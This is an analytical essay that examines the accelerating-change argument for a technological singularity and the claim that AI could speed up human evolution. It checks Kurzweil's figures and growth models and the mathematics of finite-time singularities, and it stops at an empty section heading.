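# The accelerating-change argument for a technological singularity, and the claim that AI could accelerate human evolution

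## What do the two claims say, and where do they come from?

Advocates of the accelerating-change argument hold that the rate of technological change rises over time because each advance helps people produce the next. They conclude that if this continues, it will lead to a technological singularity, a hypothetical period in which technology changes too fast for people to follow or predict. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate, expects it by 2045. A related claim is that artificial intelligence (AI) could speed up human evolution enormously, through genes, culture, or a merger between human minds and computers.

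These claims come from a chapter of autobiography, an obituary, a statistician's speculations, a science-fiction writer's talk at a NASA symposium and several popular books. Much of this writing leaves the steps of the reasoning implicit.

### The accelerating-change argument, step by step

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) gives a short version of the accelerating-change argument. Change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The recent past is therefore a poor guide to the future, although people expect roughly as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Getting from this conclusion to a singularity requires four premises.

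1. Technological change feeds on itself: each advance supplies knowledge, tools or resources that help to produce further advances.
2. Because of this feedback, the rate of technological change has risen over history and is still rising.
3. The feedback will stay strong enough to keep the rate rising, and neither physical limits nor the growing difficulty of new discoveries will cancel it first.
4. A rate that keeps rising in this way will eventually exceed the speed at which people can follow or predict events.

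Conclusion: a technological singularity lies ahead.

Premise 1 describes a feedback mechanism and premise 2 describes a historical record, so premise 1 could be true even if premise 2 is false. For example, better instruments may help every chemist, but chemistry could still slow down if the remaining compounds become harder to find. A rising rate in the past also doesn't establish premise 3, because many things grow quickly before they level off.

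Premise 4 looks the safest of the four, but it depends on who is trying to follow the changes. Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that, to "unenhanced biological humanity", the changes will appear to rupture human history. People who had merged with their machines might keep up. So the companion claim about evolution, if true, affects whether the first claim's conclusion holds, and for whom.

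Advocates also differ in how much they claim. Yudkowsky separates the modest thesis that change accelerates from the stronger thesis that technological change follows smooth, typically exponential curves. On the stronger thesis, forecasters can use these curves to predict when particular technologies will arrive. A person can accept the modest thesis without trusting those predictions.

### Fast, exponential, and faster than exponential

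Writers use "accelerating" to describe several patterns of growth, and much of the dispute depends on which one they mean. The table shows how long each successive doubling takes under three patterns, for a quantity that starts at 10 units.

| Doubling | Fast but steady: adds 10 units a year | Exponential: doubles every 10 years | Doubling time halves each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
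| 20 to 40 | 2 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 40 to 80 | 4 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 80 to 160 | 8 years | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| 160 to 320 | 16 years | 10 years | 1.25 years |
| All five | 31 years | 50 years | 38.75 years |

Steady growth reaches 320 first. It is fast, but it does not accelerate. The quantity gains 10 units every year, so the next doubling would take 32 years.

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by a constant factor in each unit of time, so the doubling time stays fixed. A quantity that starts at 10 units and doubles every decade gains 10 units in the first decade, 20 in the second and 40 in the third. Its growth accelerates in absolute terms, but its proportional growth rate stays constant. An exponential curve never reaches infinity in finite time.

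In the last column, the doubling time itself shrinks. This is super-exponential growth, which eventually overtakes any exponential, however slowly it starts. With these numbers, the sixth doubling takes seven and a half months, the seventh takes less than four, and the entire infinite series of doublings fits within forty years of the start. Mathematicians call the point where such a series ends, here the forty-year mark, a finite-time singularity. Not all super-exponential growth has one, because the doubling times may shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite.

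A doubling time also depends on which quantity is being measured. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a review for policy makers, lists quantities that different authors have used to show acceleration, including intelligence, computations per second per dollar, economic growth rates, and energy rate density, which is the energy that flows through a system per unit of mass and time. These need not move together. For example, computing could get exponentially cheaper for a century while the economy grew at a constant 2 per cent a year.

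### From Henry Adams to Ray Kurzweil

The American historian Henry Adams quantified the idea in 1904. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography, he used coal to measure progress and estimated that the power the world got from it had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. In 1905 a traveller could hire 30,000 horsepower to cross the Atlantic, and halving that figure every decade gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough.

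Adams admitted that he had no statistics for earlier centuries. He suggested a doubling period of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, remarked that the period mattered little once one granted the acceleration, and carried the same ratio back to 1400 to save trouble. His only data were rough figures for sixty years of coal, so the shrinking doubling time, which would make growth faster than exponential, is an assumption.

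From this he forecast that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. He wrote that one more generation of such movement would require "a new social mind". He hedged by adding that the human mind must reach its limits if it grew as a vegetable does.

*John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician, brought the word "singularity" into the subject. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers, including Eden, treat the line as von Neumann's own forecast, but Ulam did not put it in quotation marks or say which of the two men chose the word.

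The statistician I. J. Good made a different argument, one that does not rely on coal figures or any other trend. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defines this as a machine that far surpasses every human being at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Vinge (1993) quotes the core of this reasoning in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but this did not happen.

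Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, joined the two strands. Computer hardware had improved along a steady curve for decades, and largely on that ground he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, adding that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He named four routes to it:

- computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that wake up together with their users;
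- interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge argued that once such minds drove progress, it would be much faster and would include creating still more intelligent minds on a still shorter timescale. He was less certain of the outcome than his title suggests. He also described a future in which runaway progress never happens, because people cannot automate the design work that faster chips require and hardware levels off early in the twenty-first century.

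The roboticist Hans Moravec reasoned from the falling price of computing. In *Mind Children* (1988), as Moravec (1998) recounted, he predicted humanlike performance in forty years, on personal computers costing ten thousand dollars. Kurzweil then widened the idea into a "law of accelerating returns", the claim that evolutionary processes, both biological and technological, progress at an exponentially rising rate. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his predictions of an AI able to do everything a human can do by 2029 and the singularity by 2045.

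### Three ideas under one word

By the 2000s "singularity" had come to cover several theses at once. Yudkowsky complained of "Singularity paste" and sorted the discussion into three schools.

*Accelerating change* is the thesis set out in the premises above. Yudkowsky lists Kurzweil as an advocate.

Good's *intelligence explosion* thesis holds that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the thesis's strong form, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence rises rapidly until it reaches physical limits.

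The *event horizon* thesis is Vinge's, and is named after the boundary around a black hole from behind which no light returns. Predicting the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would require playing chess at its level. Similarly, the strong form of the thesis holds that nobody can predict a future shaped by minds smarter than ours. Yudkowsky calls this the original meaning of "singularity" and credits Vinge with the word, although Vinge had quoted Ulam's 1958 use of it. Vinge thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

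One can accept any one of these three ideas and reject the other two. If growing numbers of human researchers with ever better tools kept speeding technology up, but no machine ever designed a better machine, that would be accelerating change alone, which is roughly what Adams described. An intelligence explosion could start without any earlier acceleration, if technology had advanced slowly at a fixed rate for a thousand years before one laboratory built Good's machine. The event horizon requires neither acceleration nor an explosion. Biologists might produce a few people far cleverer than anyone before them, by a method that neither the biologists nor those people could improve on. On Vinge's reasoning, the rest of us still could not foresee what those people would do. An explosion also need not make everything unpredictable, just as a spectator who could not name Deep Blue's next move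 could still sensibly bet on it to win.

Yudkowsky finds that the modest forms of the three theses support one another, while the strong forms tend to conflict. For example, extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts the event horizon thesis, because it amounts to outguessing a superhuman mind. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion thesis, because progress would no longer run at the pace that human engineers set.

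Eden instead finds three elements in every careful account of a singularity, namely acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. His example of someone who does not accept all three is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who agrees that change accelerates and that superintelligence may emerge, but denies that its arrival would be a sharper break than earlier leaps in complexity.

Kurzweil and Vinge, the chief popularisers of the word "singularity", each predicted one that does not require infinite growth, so evidence against infinite growth is not evidence against either prediction. The word's mathematical sound can cause confusion here. *Machines of Loving Grace* explains a singularity as the point at which a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity, and takes the function to be the rate of progress. Kurzweil, however, wrote that growth rates would stay finite, though extreme.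 In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) explained that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, and not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite.

### The claim about human evolution

The second claim has no standard formulation. Writers mention it in passing, often in the same books as the first, and they mean different things by evolution. In biology, evolution is change in the heritable traits of a population across generations. The change must occur in a population, so one person who learns or grows stronger has not evolved. The trait must also pass from parents to children, chiefly through DNA.

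The genetic version easily fits the definition. AI would help people find out which DNA variants matter and then select embryos or edit their genes. Vinge's fourth route, improving the intellect biologically, would belong to this version if children inherited the improvement.

The cultural version relies on cultural inheritance, the passing on of knowledge, practices and institutions by learning. Moravec observed that humans already depend on a vast and growing body of information outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. He predicted that machines would learn to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, after which culture could evolve without human biology and our DNA would be "out of a job". It is doubtful whether what evolved then would still be humanity, and a successor that displaces a species does not speed up that species' evolution.

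In the merger version, people join with their machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil's prediction that by 2045 we will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" this way. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test. But children do not inherit workstations or brain implants through their genes, so each generation would have to acquire them again. Merger therefore counts as evolution only in a wider sense, in which something other than DNA carries the change forward.

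A statement that covers all three versions has to be a reconstruction, and might run as follows.

1. The pace of human evolution depends on how quickly new variants arise, how quickly some of them replace others, and how quickly the next generation inherits the result.
2. AI could greatly speed up at least one of these steps, or find a way around it.
3. The steps that AI does not speed up would not hold the whole process to its present pace.
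4. The changes would spread through much of humanity and persist, by genetic inheritance or by something that does the same work.

Conclusion: AI could make humanity evolve enormously faster than it does now.

How large a change "enormously" implies depends on the baseline. Genes change slowly in human populations because people take decades to become parents, whereas culture can already change a great deal within one lifetime. The claim makes it easy to take the pace of genetic change as the baseline and the pace of cultural or technical change as the result. That comparison gives a huge multiple, but it would have done so long before computers existed. A fair test compares the pace of genetic change with and without AI, and does the same for culture.

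## How does Kurzweil argue from faster change to a singularity?

Kurzweil has published the fullest version of the accelerating-change argument. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) sets out the reasoning, a mathematical model and the data, and his later books repeat most of it. He thinks forecasters assume the present rate of change will continue because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight.

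### The law of accelerating returns

The law is a chain of five claims.

1. An evolutionary process uses the results of one stage to create the next. Engineers, for example, design new computers on existing ones.
2. Because of this feedback, the "returns" of the process, such as its speed or cost-effectiveness, grow exponentially.
3. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth rises too.
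4. Any single method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve. It grows slowly, then fast, then levels off as it exhausts its potential.
5. When one paradigm levels off, a new one replaces it, and the process as a whole keeps growing exponentially.

Kurzweil uses the last two claims to argue that limits will not cancel the feedback. He sees technology as a continuation of biological evolution.

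Kurzweil models the first three claims with two quantities: V, the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. It follows that W grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. For the third claim he adds N, total spending on computing. He assumes that N grows exponentially and that W grows at a rate proportional to N times V. The proportional growth rate of W then rises along with N, and the result is what he calls double exponential growth. (The solution he prints is a slip. It has the form (bᵗ)ᵗ, which is only b to the power t², and that grows more slowly than a double exponential. But his equations do have a double-exponential solution, and he fits a true double exponential to the data.)

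The model's exponential growth follows from its assumptions. If discoveries became harder to make as knowledge accumulated, a given amount of computing would add less and less knowledge, and growth at constant spending would be slower than exponential. The assumption about spending can also hold only for a while, because spending on computers can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. So the model shows what would follow if the feedback were strong enough, and the evidence that it is has to come from the historical record.

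### Forty-nine machines

Kurzweil's main example is computing. He plotted how many calculations per second a thousand dollars bought, after inflation, on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth would be a straight line. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the end of the century.

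The machines belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. In the interview *The Singularity*, Kurzweil (2001) explained how one paradigm gave way to another. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum, and then transistors took over. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest and thought the sixth paradigm would obviously be three-dimensional circuits.

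The curve he fitted to these machines gives the calculations per second that a thousand dollars buys in year y as

10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11).

On this curve, the doubling time is about four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2045. It keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the curve stays finite at every date.

This is good evidence that growth in computing did not depend on any one kind of hardware. But it is about calculations per dollar, while Kurzweil's main claim is about technological progress as a whole.

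### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of technical progress, which he calls the paradigm shift rate, doubles about every decade. From this he calculates that the twenty-first century will bring as much progress as about 20,000 years at the rate of the year 2000.

To get this figure, one has to count each decade at the rate it reaches at its end. The first decade then holds 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second holds 10 × 4 = 40, and the century holds

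10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460.

But the rate reaches each decade's closing value only at the end of that decade. Adding up the rising rate continuously gives a total of (10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,760.

The same choice explains his claim that a century of progress will take only 25 years. If each period is counted at its closing rate, two decades and a half-decade give 20 + 40 + 40 = 100 years of progress. Counted continuously, the same 25 years give 67, and a full century of progress takes about 30 years. The table also includes two more of his figures. In the public talk *Kurzweil's Law*, Kurzweil (2005) equated progress over the next 90 years with that of the last 10,000. In 2001 he equated the twentieth century with 25 years of progress, which he reduced to 20 in *The Singularity is Near*.

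| Period | At closing rates | Continuously | Kurzweil's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twentieth century | 20 | 14 | 25, later 20 |
| First 25 years of the twenty-first | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| First 90 years of the twenty-first | 10,220 | 7,370 | 10,000 |
| Whole twenty-first century | 20,460 | 14,760 | 20,000 |

The overcount barely weakens his argument. Ten doublings separate the two centuries, so by either method the twenty-first brings 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth. He also believes the doubling time is shrinking, which would make both totals too low.

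### What is a year of progress?

It is much less clear what Kurzweil's 20,000 "years of progress" measure. "A year of progress at the rate of 2000" is a unit only if the world gained a definite amount of something in 2000. Computing power did grow by a definite amount that year, but the gain can be measured in more than one way. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, doublings come 3.4 times as fast in 2100 as in 2000. If a year of progress means the number of doublings achieved in 2000, the century contains about 196 years of progress. If it means the number of calculations per second added in 2000, the century contains about 10⁴⁹ years. Both figures describe the same machines, and neither is close to 20,000. If computing power simply doubled at a fixed pace, counting doublings would give exactly 100 years of progress per century, with no acceleration.

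Kurzweil measures change in paradigm shifts, and he says the time between them halves every decade. This result depends on what counts as a shift. His examples include the first cells, the body plans of the Cambrian period, fire, the wheel and the World Wide Web. He gives no rule for deciding which developments qualify, and no reason to count the first cells and the web as equal steps. Anyone who counts smaller changes in recent, better-documented periods will find shorter gaps there, whether or not progress has sped up. His chart of historical milestones has the same weakness.

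Kurzweil's partial answer is to point to more than forty graphs in his 2005 book, covering many technologies and timescales, which he says all show exponential growth. The graphs help establish a pattern across many separate measures, but they don't provide a common unit. By his own 2001 figures, the power of wireless communication doubled every 10 to 11 months, while the length of a typical component halved only about every four years. Combining these into one overall rate requires deciding how much each counts, and the ten-year doubling time depends on that decision.

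### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

Even if one accepts the decade-long doubling, it does not give a date for the singularity. Kurzweil (2006) wrote in *Reinventing humanity* that exponential growth is almost unnoticeable at first and turns explosive beyond the "knee of the curve". But a pure exponential has no knee, because every stretch has the same shape. The apparent bend depends on the scale of the chart. For a quantity that doubles every decade, extending the vertical axis to values a hundred times larger moves the bend about 66 years later. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the trends behind productivity were just entering their explosive phase, and in 2024 he put the start of the steep part in the early 2020s.

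To get a date from the curve, Kurzweil needs a separate threshold, and he uses the computing capacity of the human brain. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By 2005 he was using a round figure of 10¹⁶ and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020.

Kurzweil accepts that hardware alone does not produce intelligence. He expected researchers to develop the software by scanning the brain to learn its methods. The resolution of brain scans was doubling roughly every year, so he expected effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s. He combined his hardware and software forecasts to predict human-level AI by 2029. His criterion is the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges cannot tell it from a person in a text conversation.

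Kurzweil bases his 2045 date for the singularity on a comparison with the whole human race. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a commentary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reconstructs the steps of his argument.

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
2. In the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines will therefore add at least 10²⁶, as much as all human brains combined.
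3. By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶, so each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
4. An expansion that large will be a profound and disruptive transformation, whereas the expansion of the early 2030s will not yet be large enough.

Between steps 2 and 3, computing per dollar grows a billionfold in about fifteen years. That takes thirty doublings, or one every six months. The argument depends on the doubling time continuing to shrink. At one doubling a year, the rate around 2000, the same growth would take until the 2060s.

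AI Impacts asks why a billion times human capacity should mark the singularity, when matching human capacity in the early 2030s could already be disruptive. They see the billion as at most an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened. They also note that Kurzweil never compares how fast software and hardware improve, so his argument doesn't show that the software will be ready in time.

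Kurzweil replies to people who think he underestimates the brain that, on his curve, a thousandfold error would delay the hardware by only about 9 years, and a billionfold error by about 24. This is a fair defence of his dates against errors in neuroscience, but his choice of a billion times human capacity as the threshold similarly adds about 15 years.

Kurzweil explains why people would lose track of events with something close to Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles. Computing capacity alone would not explain it. He asks readers to imagine a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster. A year of their work would be like a millennium of ours, and they would use some of it to make themselves faster still. His singularity therefore depends on machines that can do research,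 and smooth growth in computing power does not guarantee them.

### What he changed in 2024

Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) but changed several of the claims behind them. He has kept to the dates elsewhere too, and Recurrent Ventures' *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* quotes him calling 2029 "the consistent date I've predicted".

In 2001 Kurzweil applied his law of accelerating returns to all technology and to every evolutionary process. His 2024 version covers information technologies, which get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He now says that computing per dollar doubles about every sixteen months and that its history forms a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart. Such a line represents ordinary exponential growth, without the upward bend that had surprised him in 2001. By his figures, a dollar bought about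 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, whereas his 2001 curve implies a factor of about 220,000 over the same period.

At sixteen months each, thirty doublings take forty years, so the earlier calculation would now put the singularity in the 2070s instead of 2045, unless spending rose far faster than Kurzweil assumed. He keeps the 2045 date but describes the event differently. In 2005 he described the singularity as the point at which progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow. In 2024 he describes it as the merger of people with AI, which he expects to extend our minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. The figure is a billionfold in the statement that Recurrent Ventures quotes. He also stresses that "singularity" is a metaphor for our present inability to comprehend the change, and that people will enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt. Such a merger could happen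 without any further acceleration, so evidence for it would not automatically support the original argument.

### Why expect another paradigm?

The argument also fails if no new paradigm arrives when the old one runs out. Critics often compare technology to rabbits in Australia, which multiply exponentially until they run short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that the resources technology draws on are nearly unlimited. In his view, each stage provides better tools for the next, and human ingenuity and changing markets supply variety. He grants that matter and energy limit computation, but thinks we will not approach that limit this century. He also thinks physics allows a sixth paradigm, since the brain already computes in three dimensions.

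These are reasons to think a successor is possible, but Kurzweil relies mostly on precedent to claim that one will come. He counts four times in the history of computing when one paradigm replaced another, and in his 2005 talk he said that new paradigms "always arise". Four cases from one industry are weak evidence for "always", especially when that industry is famous because its growth never stopped. In spaceflight, by contrast, astronauts landed on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972, and then nobody went back for more than fifty years. Kurzweil could answer that rockets are not information technology, and his narrower law of 2024 makes this answer easier to give. But he then needs another claim to conclude that all human life will be transformed. He made that claim in 2005, when he said that information technology will ultimately underlie everything of value.

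A successor also has to arrive on time and bring a large enough improvement. If each paradigm multiplies computing power a thousandfold over twenty years, power doubles every two years. If the next paradigm takes forty years to bring the same gain, the doubling time rises to four years. A series of S-curves can therefore add up to exponential growth, faster growth or a slowdown. Kurzweil had predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, but in 2024 he was still describing the successors to transistors as future technology. This does not refute him, because computing had kept getting cheaper, but the switch to a sixth paradigm has yet to be tested.

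He also argues more generally that the overall progress of information technology is predictable, even though the fate of one company or project is not. He compares this to a gas, whose behaviour physicists can predict very accurately without being able to predict the path of a single molecule. The analogy works fairly well within a paradigm, where thousands of engineers make small improvements and their individual failures average out. It works badly for the replacement of a paradigm, which by his own count happened four times in a century, too few for a reliable average.

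The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis has long argued that everything subject to competition eventually meets limits, so Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an endless exponential (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so past data alone can hardly settle the question. Modis's method can also mislead. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to stabilise at around 72 per cent, though he called the forecast notional. In the United States the figure has since reached about 92 per cent.

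### From a hardware trend to a destiny

Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, also make the broader historical criticism that Kurzweil began with a pattern in computer hardware and ended with a purpose for the universe. He extends the law back to the Big Bang and forward to a time when intelligence fills the cosmos. In the 2001 interview, Kurzweil said that progressing ever faster is "part of our destiny and part of the destiny of evolution". This lets him present the outcome as inevitable. Sceptics such as Modis would dispute that, since a war or an economic crisis could change the course of technology. Fisher and Severini warn that belief in inevitability can reinforce itself, because states and companies that expect transformative AI will race to build it first.

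Kurzweil had already answered part of this in his 2001 essay, where he wrote that words like "destiny" describe where the process ends up and are not the basis for his predictions. He said the driving force is economic. When his company sold speech-recognition software, each slightly better version raised sales, the previous one fetched perhaps a quarter of the price, and the company could not give away the one before that. In his account, thousands of small steps like this, each profitable on its own, lead towards intelligent machines without anyone aiming at a singularity. Political opposition does not worry him, and he compares ethical debates to stones in a stream, which the water flows around.

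This is a good answer to the charge that his forecasts rest on faith, because it explains why firms keep trying to improve their products and why it would be hard for any one of them to stop. But it doesn't explain why their efforts should keep succeeding at an exponential rate. Drug companies, for example, have a strong incentive to cure Alzheimer's disease but have not yet managed to do it.

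## When does accelerating growth become a mathematical singularity?

Kurzweil's fitted curve for computing power keeps getting steeper but stays finite at every date. Other equations with the same kind of feedback reach infinity at a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. This happens only if growth speeds up further growth strongly enough.

### How strong must the feedback be?

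Let A be the level of technology, on whatever scale one measures it, and let dA/dt be the speed at which A is rising at a given moment. Economists often describe feedback with the equation

dA/dt = kAʳ.

Here k sets the overall pace and r sets the strength of the feedback. With r = 0, there is no feedback and A rises at a constant speed. Doubling A doubles the speed when r = 1 and quadruples it when r = 2.

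In the long run, r matters because it determines how long each doubling takes compared with the one before. Going from 2A to 4A adds twice as much as going from A to 2A, but A increases 2ʳ times as fast, so the later doubling takes 2/2ʳ times as long as the earlier one.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as long | Straight line |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | Proportional to the square of time |
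| 1 | The same | Exponential |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times as long | Infinite at a finite date |
| 2 | Half as long | Infinite at a finite date |

When r is above 1, the doubling times form a shrinking geometric series, with each doubling taking q times as long as the one before. If the first takes D years, the infinitely many doublings take D/(1 − q) years in total, which is 2D for r = 2 and about 15D for r = 1.1. A therefore passes every finite level within that time.

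The case r = 2 has a simple exact solution. With k = 1 and A starting at 1, it is

A = 1/(1 − t).

To check this, take a short time h. During it, A rises by

1/(1 − t − h) − 1/(1 − t) = h / [(1 − t)(1 − t − h)].

Dividing by h gives the average speed. As h shrinks, that speed approaches 1/(1 − t)², which equals A², so the formula satisfies the equation. A reaches 2 at t = 1/2, 4 at t = 3/4, 8 at t = 7/8 and 16 at t = 15/16, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. At t = 1 the formula divides by zero. An exponential that starts at the same level and speed reaches only about 2.7 by then. The curve 1/(1 − t) is a hyperbola, so economists call this kind of growth hyperbolic.

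Moravec was surprised that setting the exponent r to 2 was enough to produce a singularity, and he looked at what happens closer to 1. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) found that A reaches infinity at t = n when r is 1 + 1/n. The singularity comes later as r approaches 1, but it disappears only when r is exactly 1. If technology starts out growing at 2 per cent a year, it reaches infinity in 50 years with r = 2, in 500 years with r = 1.1, and in 5,000 years with r = 1.01. No historical data are accurate enough to distinguish an r of 1.01 from an r of 1, so they can't show whether technology would reach infinity in 5,000 years or never.

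### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With powers of A, growth is either exponential or slower, or it reaches infinity at a finite date. Other equations allow something in between. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a general test in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Write f(A) for the speed of growth at level A. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the car's speed. Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity gives the total wait:

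total wait = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

If this integral converges, meaning that the sum stays below some finite number, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Otherwise, A never reaches infinity. Ord calls this convergence requirement the blow-up condition. Growth must also never stall, so f(A) has to stay above zero at every level of A.

The equation dA/dt = A log A, with the natural logarithm, gives growth that is faster than exponential but does not become infinite in finite time. The proportional growth rate is log A, which rises as A rises. Because log A grows at a rate equal to itself, it grows exponentially, so A is an exponential of an exponential. This is called double-exponential growth.

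If A starts at 2, it reaches 2ᴺ at time log N. The first doubling takes 0.69 units of time, and the next three take 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22. A reaches 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits, after about 6.9 units. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but A is still finite at every time because log N has no upper limit as N grows.

Kurzweil preferred this form. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he showed that any power above 1 leads to infinity. He found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world of finite matter and energy, so he rejected such powers and suggested that knowledge W grows at the rate W + W log W. The logarithm came from a model of networks. When the internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises but less than doubles. If the value to each of n users grows as log n, the total value grows as n log n. Ord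 independently reached a similar justification. If each of A researchers contributes in proportion to log A, because they benefit a little from one another's work, total progress is proportional to A log A.

The network argument gives some reason to expect a logarithm, but the appeal to finite resources does not, because a double exponential also eventually outgrows any finite resource. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) asks why spending on computing should grow at a fixed exponential rate regardless of knowledge, as it does in the model Kurzweil used to explain his double exponential. If knowledge (W) made the economy richer and spending rose in proportion to W, knowledge would grow at a rate proportional to W² and reach infinity at a finite date. If spending rose only as the logarithm of W, knowledge would not reach infinity at a finite date. Whether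 Kurzweil's assumptions lead to infinity therefore depends on how knowledge affects spending, which he left out of his model.

A run of rising growth rates does not settle the question either. Ord imagines a measure of AI capability, A, that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the pattern continues, A rises roughly as e raised to the power 0.05t², where t is time in months. This is faster than exponential growth, but A stays finite at all times. Whether a singularity occurs depends on how fast A grows at every level up to infinity, and rapid growth later can make up for slow growth now. Nobody can therefore tell from a finite record whether a singularity lies ahead unless they assume a form for the growth equation.

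### When progress comes in rounds

These equations all treat feedback as continuous, so that any gain immediately helps to produce the next. Real feedback takes time. For example, engineers must design a faster chip, and a factory must make it, before anyone can use it to design another. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone placed near its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart. He calls the time each round takes the "generation time", though the more general name is cycle time.

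If the cycle time never changes, A cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however large the gains are, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. For example, if A starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it, the successive values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, which is roughly double-exponential growth. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each round takes one unit, the step-by-step version has only reached 2 by then.

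Ord proves that growth in rounds has a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- the cycle times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit before some date;
- the gains add up to infinity, so that those rounds carry A past every level.

A singularity requires the cycle times to add up to a finite total, and they may not do so even if they shrink towards zero. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total grows without limit. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, which is barely shorter, the total is about 100.6 years.

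The gains, by contrast, can be tiny. Ord compares two extreme processes. In one, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2ᴬ, yet A never reaches infinity. In the other, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A, but A reaches infinity because the rounds fit into a finite time and the shrinking gains add up without limit.

However, over any period that people care about, a process that reaches infinity can grow more slowly than one that never does. If both start at A = 1, the process that never reaches infinity grows to a 620-digit number in 25 months. The process that reaches infinity in year 101 has reached only about 500 by the end of year 100.

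Ord also warns against using doubling time to identify a singularity, because it combines the length of a round with the size of its gain. If the gains grow quickly enough, the doubling time can approach zero even though every round still takes a month. Growth is then faster than exponential, but it cannot reach infinity in a finite time.

### Two years, one year, six months

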